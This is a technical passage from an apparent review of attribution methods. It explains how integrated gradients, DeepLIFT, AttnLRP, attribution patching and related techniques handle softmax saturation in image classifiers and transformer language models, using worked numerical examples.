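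The coefficients may matter little because the maps they multiply may be similar across classes. Gur and colleagues found that FullGrad produces much the same map whichever class it explains. If all the logits had the same map, the final result would be that map multiplied by the total uncertainty, whatever the coefficients were. This would explain how a rule that assigns most of the credit to irrelevant classes could still highlight the right pixels.

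UA-Backprop's advantage over FullGrad in the patch test may come from combining many normalised maps, which would smooth out noise, and not from how the rule divides credit. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. The advantage was largest there, with UA-Backprop finding 37.5% of the patches and FullGrad 29.5%, although UA-Backprop's coefficients are closest to uniform with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, both methods found 28.5%. Repeating the tests with uniform coefficients would test this explanation.

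The result depends on the choice of map. When Wang and colleagues replaced FullGrad with other methods in the last step, the result on MNIST at the 2% limit ranged from 0.519 with plain gradients to 0.673 with gradient times input. On SVHN, FullGrad was the best of the four methods they tried.

Later work also casts some doubt on the blurring test. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a similar test with other uncertainty attribution methods. On MNIST, the ranking of the methods varied a lot from image to image, with an average rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 would mean the same ranking every time. On a table of wine measurements, where the test replaced values instead of blurring pixels, the correlation was 0.85.

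Schiller and colleagues point out that removing information can make an input unlike the training data, and so create new uncertainty. Wang and colleagues partly guarded against this by adjusting the blur for each image and reporting medians. But their 2% results on MNIST come from only 100 images, so a difference like 0.648 versus 0.691 may not mean much.

### Explaining uncertainty without softmax coefficients

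More recent methods avoid the coefficient rule. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, measure uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble's predictions. They explain each member's prediction separately, with LRP or gradient times input, then compute the covariance of the explanations across members. The resulting matrix has one entry for every pair of features. If each member's attributions add up to its prediction, the entries add up to the variance.

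For example, suppose one member gives feature 1 a credit of 3 and feature 2 a credit of 1, and another member gives each feature a credit of 1. Their predictions are 4 and 2, which have a variance of 1. All of this variance is attributed to feature 1, because both members give feature 2 the same credit.

If the credits were (3, 1) and (1, 3), both predictions would be 4 and the variance would be zero. Each feature would have a variance of 1, but the pair's two covariance entries would be -1 each, cancelling the features' variances. A map that keeps only those variances would therefore show uncertainty where the ensemble has none. Bley and colleagues also offer a version that divides the covariance entries equally between the two features, which gives zero for both here. This version can give a feature negative credit, showing that it reduces uncertainty.

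They tested the method on regression problems, where the networks predict a number and need no softmax. For a classifier, one must choose which output's variance to explain. Schiller and colleagues used the predicted class's probability, which saturates. The raw logit would be a poor alternative, because a shift common to all of one member's logits would look like disagreement between members. The log-odds would avoid both problems.

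Wang, Biswas and Ji, in *Optimization-based Uncertainty Attribution Via Learning Informative Perturbations*, search for a mask marking the regions responsible for the uncertainty, rather than passing credit back through the layers. They also learn changes to those regions that reduce the uncertainty. Their stated aim is to make uncertainty attributions more faithful to the model. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues explain aleatoric uncertainty by adding an output unit that predicts the variance, then applying ordinary attribution methods to that unit.

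Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, replace the softmax itself. Their network produces a non-negative amount of evidence e_i for each class. With n classes, the probability of class i is

p_i = (e_i + 1) / (total evidence + n).

The uncertainty due to missing evidence is n divided by the same denominator. With ten classes and no evidence, it is 1. If two of the classes have 45 units of evidence each and the rest have none, it falls to 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the conflict between the two. Jeong and colleagues make separate maps for missing and conflicting evidence. They weight each class's attributions by its evidence divided by the denominator, so a class without evidence gets no weight.

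They chose FullGrad partly because of the shift invariance problem, arguing that its attributions add up exactly to the output. Exact summation isn't enough, because FullGrad would divide a shifted logit just as exactly. Their network avoids the problem because it has no softmax. Without one, adding 10 units of evidence to every class in the example would lower the two leading probabilities from 0.46 to 0.28, so the training loss can determine the absolute level of the evidence.

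## Measuring change from a baseline instead of a gradient at one point

Two families of methods compare the input with a baseline instead of relying on the gradient at a single point. One averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and the other passes differences in activation back through the network.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, follows a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x and averages the gradients along it. For an output F,

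credit of input i = (x_i - x'_i) × (average of dF/dx_i over the line).

Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, F changes at a rate equal to the sum of (x_i - x'_i) × dF/dx_i over the inputs. Integrating that rate along the line gives F(x) - F(x'). Integrating each term separately gives that input's credit, so the credits add up to the change in F.

For example, a two-class classifier with a single input x might give the target class a probability of sigmoid(10x), or 1 / (1 + exp(-10x)). Moving x from a baseline of 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99995, a change of 0.49995. The gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.00045, so gradient times input gives x less than a thousandth of the change it caused. Integrated gradients gives x the full 0.49995 because it integrates the gradient along the whole path from 0 to 1, including the steep part of the curve near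 the baseline. About 90% of the rise happens in the first 29% of the path.

In the running example, gradient times input gave unit A a credit of 0.23 and unit B 0.07. Together these fell well short of 0.51, the probability's rise from the point where both units were inactive. Integrated gradients with that point as the baseline gives A 0.34 and B 0.17, which add up to 0.51. B gets a larger share of the credit than before because it also raises class 2's logit, and class 2 has a rival weight of only 0.5 at the start of the path, compared with 0.731 at the end.

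### The error from taking steps

Software approximates the average by computing gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into equal steps and use the gradient at the end of each. With five steps, this recovers only 0.251 of the 0.49995 in the sigmoid example, because the first gradient is taken at x = 0.2, where the curve is already flattening. It takes about 50 steps to get within 5%. Using the midpoint of each step gives 0.499 with just five steps, but this works so well only because the curve is smooth.

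Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the credits add up to the change in output, and taking more steps if they don't. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the error levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral language models, while a Qwen model needed more and was run with 1,000. *XU-RS* (2026) uses 512 steps for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of the other five. That is 28% as many steps as using 2,048 for every baseline, but we can't tell how much accuracy it lost without a run that does so.

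Steps can also vary in length along a single path. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) shows that the error from a step grows with the square of its length and with how fast the gradient changes there. Swain and Singhi estimated the rate of change from 200 photographs, chose one set of points to minimise the error, and used the same points for about 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average gap between the total credit and the change in output, as a fraction of that change, for the classifier Inception-v3.

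| | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal steps | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| chosen steps | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

Choosing where to place the points helps most when there are few of them. Even with 128 steps, the average error is still above the 5% target. Errors in the credits of individual pixels can be larger than the error in the total, because positive and negative errors partly cancel when the credits are added.

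We can eliminate the gap by measuring how much the output changes over each step and dividing that change among the features. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a general framework in which the gradient determines only each feature's share of the measured change. The total is then exact for any number of steps, but the shares may still be inaccurate. If we treat the running example as one step and divide the 0.51 in proportion to gradient times input at the end, A gets 0.39 and B gets 0.12, instead of 0.34 and 0.17. We can therefore no longer use completeness to check whether we have taken enough steps.

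*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) avoids this difficulty by attributing a probability to whole layers of a language model. Each layer's total is the difference between the probabilities at the two ends of its segment of the path, so the method doesn't need to divide the change within a step.

### Passing differences backwards

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs no path. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, which serves as the baseline, and records how much each unit's activation differs between them. In a linear layer, a unit's contribution is its weight multiplied by its difference. For a nonlinear function of one variable, such as ReLU or a sigmoid, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative with a ratio:

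multiplier = (difference in the function's output) / (difference in its input).

DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios backward through the layers, much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. The contributions then add up to the change in output, and one backward pass is enough to compute them.

Measuring change from a baseline solves the earlier example of saturation inside a network, where h = max(0, 1 - i_1 - i_2), the output is 1 - h, and the gradient is zero when both inputs are 1. When both inputs go from a baseline of 0 to 1, the sum inside the ReLU falls by 2 and h falls by 1, so the multiplier is one half and each input gets 0.5 of the credit. Integrated gradients gives the same answer, because the gradient for each input is 1 over the first half of the path and zero over the second.

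The two methods can disagree in deeper networks because ratios over large changes don't combine as derivatives do. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT credits.

With either method, the total credit is still limited by how far the probability can rise. In the earlier sigmoid example from Shrikumar and colleagues, where the logit is x_1 + x_2, the credit of x_1 fell from 0.5 to 0.25 when the inputs went from 50 and 0 to 100 each. The probability rises by almost 0.5 in both cases, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5 / 50 = 0.01 in the first and 0.5 / 200 = 0.0025 in the second. The evidence from x_1 doubles but its multiplier falls to a quarter, so its credit halves. Integrated gradients gives the same credits, because x_1 and x_2 have equal gradients at every point.

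Measuring a finite change avoids the zero gradient, but when the output is capped, the inputs still share a fixed total of credit. Shrikumar and colleagues advise explaining the logit instead, which gives x_1 credits of 50 and 100. For a softmax, they then subtract the average contribution over the classes.

### Flat stretches of the path

Integrated gradients also includes the parts of the path where the output hardly changes. Miglani and colleagues measured how much these parts contribute in Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs with 200 steps each. They split every path at the point where the logit of the labelled class had completed 90% of its rise.

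By completeness, the credits from the flat part add up to only 10% of the rise, but large positive and negative credits can cancel in this total. The sum of the credits' absolute values was on average 2.5 times as large for the flat part as for the steep part in Inception-v3, and 1.8 times as large in ResNet-50 and VGG-19. In Inception-v3, the ratio was still 1.6 with the split between the two parts at 99% of the rise.

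Split IG addresses saturation by keeping only the steep part of the path, so the credits add up to 90% of the change. It was tested by removing pixels from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A better ranking should give a larger area.

| | steep part only | whole path | flat part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
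| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

Maps from the steep part alone also changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the photographs. The steep part's improvements over the whole path are consistent but modest. The flat part still ranks pixels well enough to keep the two curves apart, so it carries some signal.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit may reduce the weight of the flat part without a cut-off, because every gradient then includes the factor p(1 - p). If the probability has reached 0.99 by the time the logit flattens, the factor is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 when the probability passed one half, so gradients from the flat part count about 25 times less. But if the probability levels off at one half, the factor is largest on the flat part, which then counts the most. Miglani and colleagues warn that adding the softmax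 can either mute or amplify these gradients.

The factor also reduces the weight of the start of the path if the class is improbable there. With 1,000 equally likely classes, the factor starts at about 0.001. It can also shrink informative gradients. In the sigmoid example, the logit is 10x, which rises steadily, so the last 71% of the path supplies 71% of the credit for the logit but only 10% of the credit for the probability.

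*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) replaces the cut-off with a gradual weighting. It multiplies each gradient by how fast the output is changing along the path, so a flat stretch contributes nothing. It also takes more steps where the output changes quickly, and reports that 50 steps placed this way gave maps as good as 600 equally spaced ones. The same placement made little difference to ordinary integrated gradients.

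However, weighting the gradients can break completeness. In the sigmoid example, x would get 0.833 for an output change of 0.49995. This contradicts Walker and colleagues' statement that their method keeps completeness when the output never falls along the path, since the output in this example only rises.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighting the gradients along the path breaks completeness in general. Its method averages the results from many baselines spread along the path, which the paper proves is the same as weighting each gradient by the share of baselines that come before it. With evenly spread baselines, the weight rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the credits add up to the final output minus the average output along the path.

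This emphasises the end of the path, where saturation usually occurs. In the sigmoid example, the average probability along the path is 0.931, so x gets only 0.069. Kamalov and colleagues show that their method cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third, which reduces the noise's typical size to 58%. But here it also reduces the credit to 14%, so the noise grows relative to the credit.

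### Probabilities, logits and the baseline

Lerma and Lucas argue that integrated gradients has to explain probabilities rather than logits. One of the method's attractions is implementation invariance, which means that two networks computing the same function get the same credits. If we regard the probabilities as that function, explaining a logit loses this property, because networks with identical probabilities can have different logits. They also think that vanishing gradients, the usual objection to explaining probabilities, aren't a problem for a method that collects gradients from the whole path.

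Miglani and colleagues chose logits because the softmax can add saturation, and Shrikumar and colleagues chose them because probabilities are capped. The log-odds have no upper limit and, unlike logits, depend only on the probabilities. The table shows the integrated-gradients credits for the running example and for the two altered networks from earlier, one with a bias of 8 on the target's logit and the other with A's weight to the target raised from 1 to 5. Both altered networks give the target a probability of 0.99994.

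| Credits of A and B for the target's | logit | probability | log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| original network | 2 and 2 | 0.34 and 0.17 | 1.62 and 0.76 |
| bias of 8 | 2 and 2 | 0.0004 and 0.0002 | 1.62 and 0.76 |
| A's weight raised to 5 | 10 and 2 | 0.61 and 0.06 | 9.62 and 0.76 |

Only the probability shows that the second network's prediction depended little on A, while the third's depended on it heavily. Removing A lowers the probability by 0.0003 in the second network and 0.53 in the third, close to the integrated-gradients credits of 0.0004 and 0.61. The gradient at the input gave A less than 0.001 in both. This is a good reason to use probabilities with integrated gradients to find what a prediction depended on. The log-odds are better for comparing the strength of the evidence, because they don't shrink when other evidence is already sufficient.

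The probability credits depend heavily on the baseline. In the network with a bias of 8, the target has a probability of 0.9993 even when both units are inactive, so there is almost no increase left to credit to them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the credits divide the output itself rather than just a change in it. An uninformative baseline can give the target a probability near zero if there are many classes, but with two classes the probability would be about one half. A logit of zero has no special meaning, because softmax is shift-invariant.

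A low score isn't enough to make an image a good baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope could make its score for "elephant" zero, but the credits might then reflect that change. Their black image avoids this because it contains no signal. But any black pixel in the photograph then matches the baseline, so it gets zero credit whatever its gradient. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of dark jets in which integrated gradients mostly misses the aircraft for this reason.

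### A test on networks built by hand

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* tests how well integrated gradients works when units inside a network saturate. One of its recurrent networks checks whether a string of letters contains certain pairs in order, such as an "a" followed at any distance by a "b". The network keeps counts in units whose step size is tanh(u), so a larger u means more saturation. At u = 8, gradient times input gave a blank map for the string "accb", while integrated gradients still gave credit to some letters at u = 64.

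But its maps for u = 8, 16 and 64 differed visibly, although the step sizes differ by less than 0.001. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the networks compute slightly different functions, which differ much more along the path than at its end. When a letter is at 5% of its full strength, a count that moves by tanh(0.05u) moves by 0.38 for u = 8 and by 0.997 for u = 64. Two classifiers that agree on every real input can therefore get different credits, even when we explain probabilities.

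On a network that predicts closing brackets, integrated gradients gave blank maps, as the other gradient methods did. By completeness, an exact calculation can't give a blank map when the output differs from the baseline's, so the steps probably missed the change. The same thing happens in the sigmoid example if we make it steeper. With sigmoid(1000x), the output changes by 0.5, but 100 equal steps recover only 0.0005.

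Another test deleted letters one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until no matching pair remained. For the counting network, ranking by integrated gradients meant deleting 47.5% of the string on average, close to the best possible 42.7% and better than the 65.7% for gradient times input. For a network that makes the same classifications with a different mechanism, ranking by integrated gradients meant deleting 94.9%, about as much as when letters were deleted at random.

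### Choosing a different path

Integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input gives credits that add up to the change in output, but the split between inputs can depend on the path. Suppose the output is the smaller of x_1 and x_2, which rise from 0 to 1 and 3 respectively. On the straight line, x_1 is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. If we raise x_1 first and then x_2, the output changes only while x_2 is rising, so x_2 gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

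The reason for favouring the straight line from the baseline to the input is that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Sarpong and Commey note that such proofs start by assuming a particular class of methods.

Salek and Enguehard argue that following a straight path from the baseline to the input can give misleading credits in saturated classifiers. They trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and explained its log-probabilities. The output was nearly constant away from the boundary, so they expected points well inside the same group to get similar credits. But some straight paths ran mostly through the steep region at the boundary, which gave one coordinate a large positive credit and the other a large negative one. Their method bends the path to avoid steep gradients.

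They also propose a stricter form of completeness, in which the absolute values of the credits must add up to the absolute change in output. They give a proof that their kind of path satisfies it, but it can't hold for every function. If the output is x_1 - x_2, and x_1 rises from 0 to 3 while x_2 rises from 0 to 1, every path gives credits of 3 and -1. Their absolute values add up to 4, but the output changes by only 2. Evidence against a class should get negative credit, so it isn't clear that we should want a condition that rules out credits of opposite sign.

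Other methods change what the path passes through. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) averages the model's response over a distribution of inputs at each point, and gradually reveals more about the features. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* introduces the large structures of an image before the fine detail, because fine detail can cause erratic gradients. In its evaluation, a map scores higher if the classifier's confidence rises quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are restored and falls quickly when they are removed. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the coarse-to-fine path scored 0.342, compared with 0.159 for the straight line.

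The same comparison included IG², which follows steeper gradients to avoid saturation. It scored 0.182 on ImageNet, slightly higher than the straight line, but only 0.019 on a dataset of flowers, where the straight line scored 0.177. IG² used a random reference instead of a black image, so its baseline may have contributed to the difference.

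## Softmax layers in language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Most current models are transformers, which use softmax in two places. At the output, softmax turns the logits, one per vocabulary token, into probabilities, as in an image classifier but usually with tens of thousands of classes or more. Inside the model, softmax controls how much information passes to each token from earlier ones.

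The second use of softmax is in attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and each comparison gives an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which add to one. The head's output for the token is the average of the values, weighted by these weights.

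Explaining a logit avoids the output softmax. It doesn't avoid the attention softmaxes, which lie between the input and the logit.

### Explaining a logit or a logit difference

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* starts from the logit of the correct next token. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the model's final internal state. The method passes the correct token's unembedding vector backwards through the layers.

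It leaves out the output softmax because the softmax Jacobian vanishes when the model is highly confident about the next token. Any error made at that softmax would also spread through the rest of the backward pass, because no path goes around it. In an attention head, credit can go around the softmax by flowing through the values.

Neither reason requires a raw logit, because the log-odds don't saturate. To explain the log-odds at one prompt, we could start the method's backward pass from the correct token's vector minus a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, using the rival weights. The backward pass is linear in its starting vector, so this would still take only one pass. It would also credit components that help the correct token by lowering the other tokens' logits, which the method currently misses.

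*AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends LRP to transformers and also starts from logits. To explain the output probability instead, it suggests raising the softmax temperature (dividing the logits by a constant greater than one), but doesn't test this. With logits of 12, 2 and 1, a temperature of 4 lowers the first class's probability from 0.99994 to 0.87, so its gradient no longer vanishes. But the rival weights change from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.562 and 0.438, so the attribution now contrasts the first class with a different mix of rivals.

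Another option is to explain the difference between two logits. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this for subject-verb agreement. After "the keys on the table", for example, we would explain the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Evidence that a verb comes next raises both logits and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the evidence that the subject is plural. A good attribution should therefore give most of its positive credit to "keys".

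Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, trace a prediction back through interpretable features inside the model, and they also end at logits. In one example, the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for sport in general raise the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports, while features for basketball raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The graph's edges are linear effects, so subtracting a feature's edge to "football" from its edge to "basketball" gives its direct effect on the difference between the two logits. This would reduce the credit given to the general sport features and increase the credit given to the basketball features.

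The same choice arises in activation patching, which measures what a component does by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and leaves the country to be filled in. They take the replacement activations from the same prompt with Beijing as the city. They measure the change in the negative log-probability of "Spain", but note that the difference between the logits of "Spain" and "China" is another popular measure.

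Kramár and colleagues point out that the logit difference is linear in the final logits, which may favour methods that estimate patching effects with gradients. But it depends on the alternative answer, which may not be meaningful if several completions are plausible. It can also miss a fall in the target's probability. In the running example, with class 2 as the alternative, a component that raises class 3's logit from 1 to 4 leaves the difference between the first two logits at 2 but lowers the target's probability from 0.844 to 0.468.

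The log-probability would reflect that change, but its gradient contains the factor 1 - p. So when we average gradient estimates over many prompts, a prompt with p = 0.999 gets 1/500 of the weight of one with p = 0.5, other things being equal.

### Passing relevance through attention

The simplest way to handle an attention softmax is to treat the attention weights as fixed. The head is then linear in its values, which receive all the credit. Anthropic's first attribution graphs did this, so they showed what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to one token rather than another. According to a later Anthropic update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which extends the graphs to attention, this omission often hid the crux of how a model performed a task.

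AttnLRP passes relevance through the attention weights. A head multiplies weights by values, and the method gives half the relevance of each product to the weight and half to the value. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys.

Write x_i for the score of token i, s_i for its attention weight and r_i for the relevance that arrives at that weight. Achtibat and colleagues derive their rule from a linear approximation of the softmax, and Arras and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to gradient times input for this layer. Gradient times input credits score i with x_i × ds_j/dx_i of the weight s_j. To divide relevance instead, we multiply this by r_j / s_j:

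relevance from weight j to score i = x_i × (ds_j/dx_i) × r_j / s_j.

The derivatives are those of any softmax. For j = i, the derivative is s_i (1 - s_i), so the relevance is x_i (1 - s_i) r_i. For any other j, the derivative is -s_i s_j, so the relevance is -x_i s_i r_j. Adding these up over all the weights gives the AttnLRP rule:

R_i = x_i × (r_i - s_i × (sum of all r_j)).

The bracket compares the relevance that arrived at a token's weight with the share it would get if relevance were proportional to attention. A token gets zero if the two are equal.

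Suppose a head attends to three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Suppose also that one unit of attention to each token adds 1, 3 and 0, respectively, to the logit we want to explain. The head then adds 0.844 × 1 + 0.114 × 3 = 1.186. Half of this, 0.593, goes to the weights, which get 0.422, 0.171 and 0. The table shows what the rule passes on to the scores, and what happens if we add the same amount to all three scores.

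| Scores | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | -0.31 | 0.21 | -0.02 | -0.13 |
| 7, 5, 4 | -0.55 | 0.52 | -0.10 | -0.13 |
| 0, -2, -3 | 0 | -0.21 | 0.07 | -0.13 |

In the first row, token 1 gets negative relevance because attending to it more would take attention away from token 2, whose value is three times as large. Token 2's relevance changes sign between the first and third rows, although the head's weights and output are the same in all three. The brackets always sum to zero, so a common shift changes the individual shares but not the total.

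Adding the same vector to every key that the head compares with a query produces such a shift, because it adds the same amount to all of that query's scores. The head's behaviour doesn't change, but the relevance assigned to each token's key does. Methods such as attribution patching avoid this problem because they multiply the gradient by the difference in activations between two prompts, and the added vector cancels in that difference.

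### Where the missing relevance goes

In the example, the weights receive a total relevance of 0.593 but the scores receive -0.13, so the rule doesn't conserve relevance. If all the scores were equal, their total relevance would be zero, regardless of how much the weights received.

Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance. A softmax over n scores gives each token a weight of 1/n when every score is zero, so part of each weight doesn't come from any score. They treat this part as a hidden bias and let it absorb relevance, as biases do elsewhere in LRP. The bias also absorbs the error of the linear approximation.

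Earlier versions of LRP conserved relevance through the softmax, either by passing each weight's relevance straight to its score or by dividing the bias's share equally among the scores. Both rules can give relevance to a score of zero. A score is a sum of products of query and key entries, and the next step divides by that sum, so a score near zero can produce an enormous result. The AttnLRP rule avoids this because it multiplies by the score first. When Achtibat and colleagues explained a language model's answer to a question about Mount Everest, relevances stayed between -4 and 4 with AttnLRP but reached about 10¹⁵ with the two conserving rules. The heatmaps from those two rules looked like random noise.

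*Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses the same kind of softmax approximation and measures how much credit is lost on 200 factual prompts. The biases absorb about 2.3% per layer, which the paper calls a small proportion. Over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that would add up to about 74%, which fits the normalised gap of 0.73 that the paper reports between the credits at the input and the target logit. Gradient times input had a larger gap, 1.01, but neither method comes close to dividing up the whole logit.

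### When one token gets all the attention

An attention head often puts nearly all its weight on one token. Suppose the scores are 12, 2 and 1, so the first token has a weight of 0.99994, and only that token's value affects the logit, adding 1 per unit of attention. AttnLRP sends half the relevance to the value and half to the weights, but the relevance that reaches the scores totals only about 0.0003. The attribution correctly shows which token supplied the information, but gives almost no credit to the query and key that produced its high weight.

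Now suppose another prompt has a different key in that position, which lowers the first score from 12 to 0. The first token's weight falls from 0.99994 to 0.090, so the head's contribution falls by 0.91. The gradient with respect to the first score is only 0.000062, and multiplying it by the change of 12 gives a predicted fall of 0.0007, which is more than a thousand times too small.

Attribution patching (AtP) makes this mistake. It estimates the effect of activation patching by multiplying each component's change in activation by its gradient. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components, whereas activation patching needs a forward pass for each one. A large model can have billions of components to test if we count each neuron separately at every token of a long prompt.

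Kramár and colleagues correct the estimate by recomputing the attention softmax. For a changed query or key, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use gradients only for what happens afterwards:

estimated effect = sum over tokens j of (new s_j - old s_j) × (derivative of the output measure with respect to s_j).

In the example, this gives the full fall of 0.91. The result is exact here because the head's contribution is linear in its weights, but in a real model the later layers add error. Recomputing the weights for every key would be slow, so Kramár and colleagues give a shortcut. The whole correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

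The full method, AtP*, also handles cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient can make an important component look negligible. AtP* repeats the estimate with each layer's gradient set to zero in turn and averages the absolute values of the results. This needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

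Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, then patched them in that order and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. For the Barcelona prompt in the largest model, ordinary AtP ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax, and patching many of the components that AtP had missed changed the attention weights a lot. This is good evidence that saturated attention caused the errors.

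Ordinary AtP already beat the other approximations tested, and AtP* still missed only a small minority of components. The results were only somewhat worse on a randomly chosen prompt pair. Recomputing the softmax still helped in averages over many prompts, but correcting for cancellation helped less, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

### When several tokens carry the same information

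Recomputing the softmax after removing a token doesn't reveal that token's importance if the head can get the same information from another token. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. Suppose two tokens have equal values and share all the attention. If one is removed, its attention moves to the other and the output stays the same. Each token therefore appears unimportant, even though removing both would change the output.

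The softmax derivative shows why. If g_j is the effect of a unit of attention on token j, the gradient for its score is

s_j × (g_j - weighted average of all the g's).

When every token with a substantial weight has nearly the same g, the average is close to g_j and the gradient almost vanishes, even if no single token has a weight near one.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes only the backward pass. Before calculating the softmax derivatives, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the weights. This flattens the weights, so tokens that had almost no weight, and whose values probably differ, count for more in the average.

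For example, let the scores be 4, 4 and 0, with effects of 1, 1 and 0 per unit of attention. The table compares several estimates of how far the output falls if the first two scores drop to zero.

| | fall in output |
|---|---|
| lowering each score separately and adding the effects | 0.017 |
| ordinary gradient | 0.036 |
| gradient with a temperature of 2 | 0.24 |
| lowering both scores together | 0.32 |

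The exact derivative of the flattened softmax also includes division by the temperature, which would make the third figure 0.12. With or without that division, the figure is much closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient is. AtP* would give 0.017 because it estimates the effect of changing one key at a time.

Flattening also reduces ordinary saturation, but less than recomputing the softmax does. With scores of 12, 2 and 1, the predicted fall at a temperature of 2 is 0.13, while the true fall is 0.91.

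Edin and colleagues compare the problem to a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner. Stopping only one soldier wouldn't save the prisoner, so testing the soldiers one at a time would suggest that neither was responsible. They acknowledge that the joint effect isn't always the right one to estimate. Their method assumes that all the interacting scores change together, but if an upstream change would alter only one of them, the separate effect is the relevant one.

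They looked for self-repair among the 1% of attention weights with the most influence on the output. They counted a case if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and all such tokens had nearly equal effects. Every input had cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately, and the flattened gradients matched the joint effect better than ordinary gradients did.

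### How much the temperature contributes

GIM makes two other changes to the backward pass. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as fixed, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. This halving is much like AttnLRP's half-and-half division.

In the main test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a method ranks the connections inside a language model. The benchmark then keeps only the highest-ranked connections, in sets of increasing size, and measures how much of the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers remains. The score is the area under the resulting curve. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for the ordinary gradient estimate.

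If the selected connections matched the whole model perfectly at every size, the score would be 1. Higher scores mean the selected connections produce a larger logit difference than the whole model, which happens when a method leaves out connections that oppose the correct answer. On a second measure, which penalises any departure from the whole model, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues object to that measure because it ranks connections by absolute value, so it penalises a method for correctly finding negative ones.

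In a separate test on input tokens, they removed each change in turn, using five models and six datasets. Comprehensiveness is the relative drop in output when the highest-ranked tokens are replaced, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the lowest-ranked tokens are replaced, so lower is better. The table shows our averages of their 30 results for each version.

| | comprehensiveness | sufficiency |
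|---|---|---|
| full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| without fixed normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| without halved gradients | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softmax temperature makes the least difference. For one model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, comprehensiveness was better without it on five of the six datasets. Edin and colleagues expect improvements on input tokens to carry over to connections because the gradient calculations are the same. The temperature might matter more for connections that feed queries and keys, but the benchmark scores don't separate its effect from those of the other two.

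### Whether to go through the attention softmax at all

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP, a version of LRP that treats attention weights as fixed. The paper uses BERT, an older and smaller language model, to classify the sentiment of short texts (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDb). It measures how much the predicted class's logit changes when each token is masked, then checks how well each method's relevances correlate with these changes.

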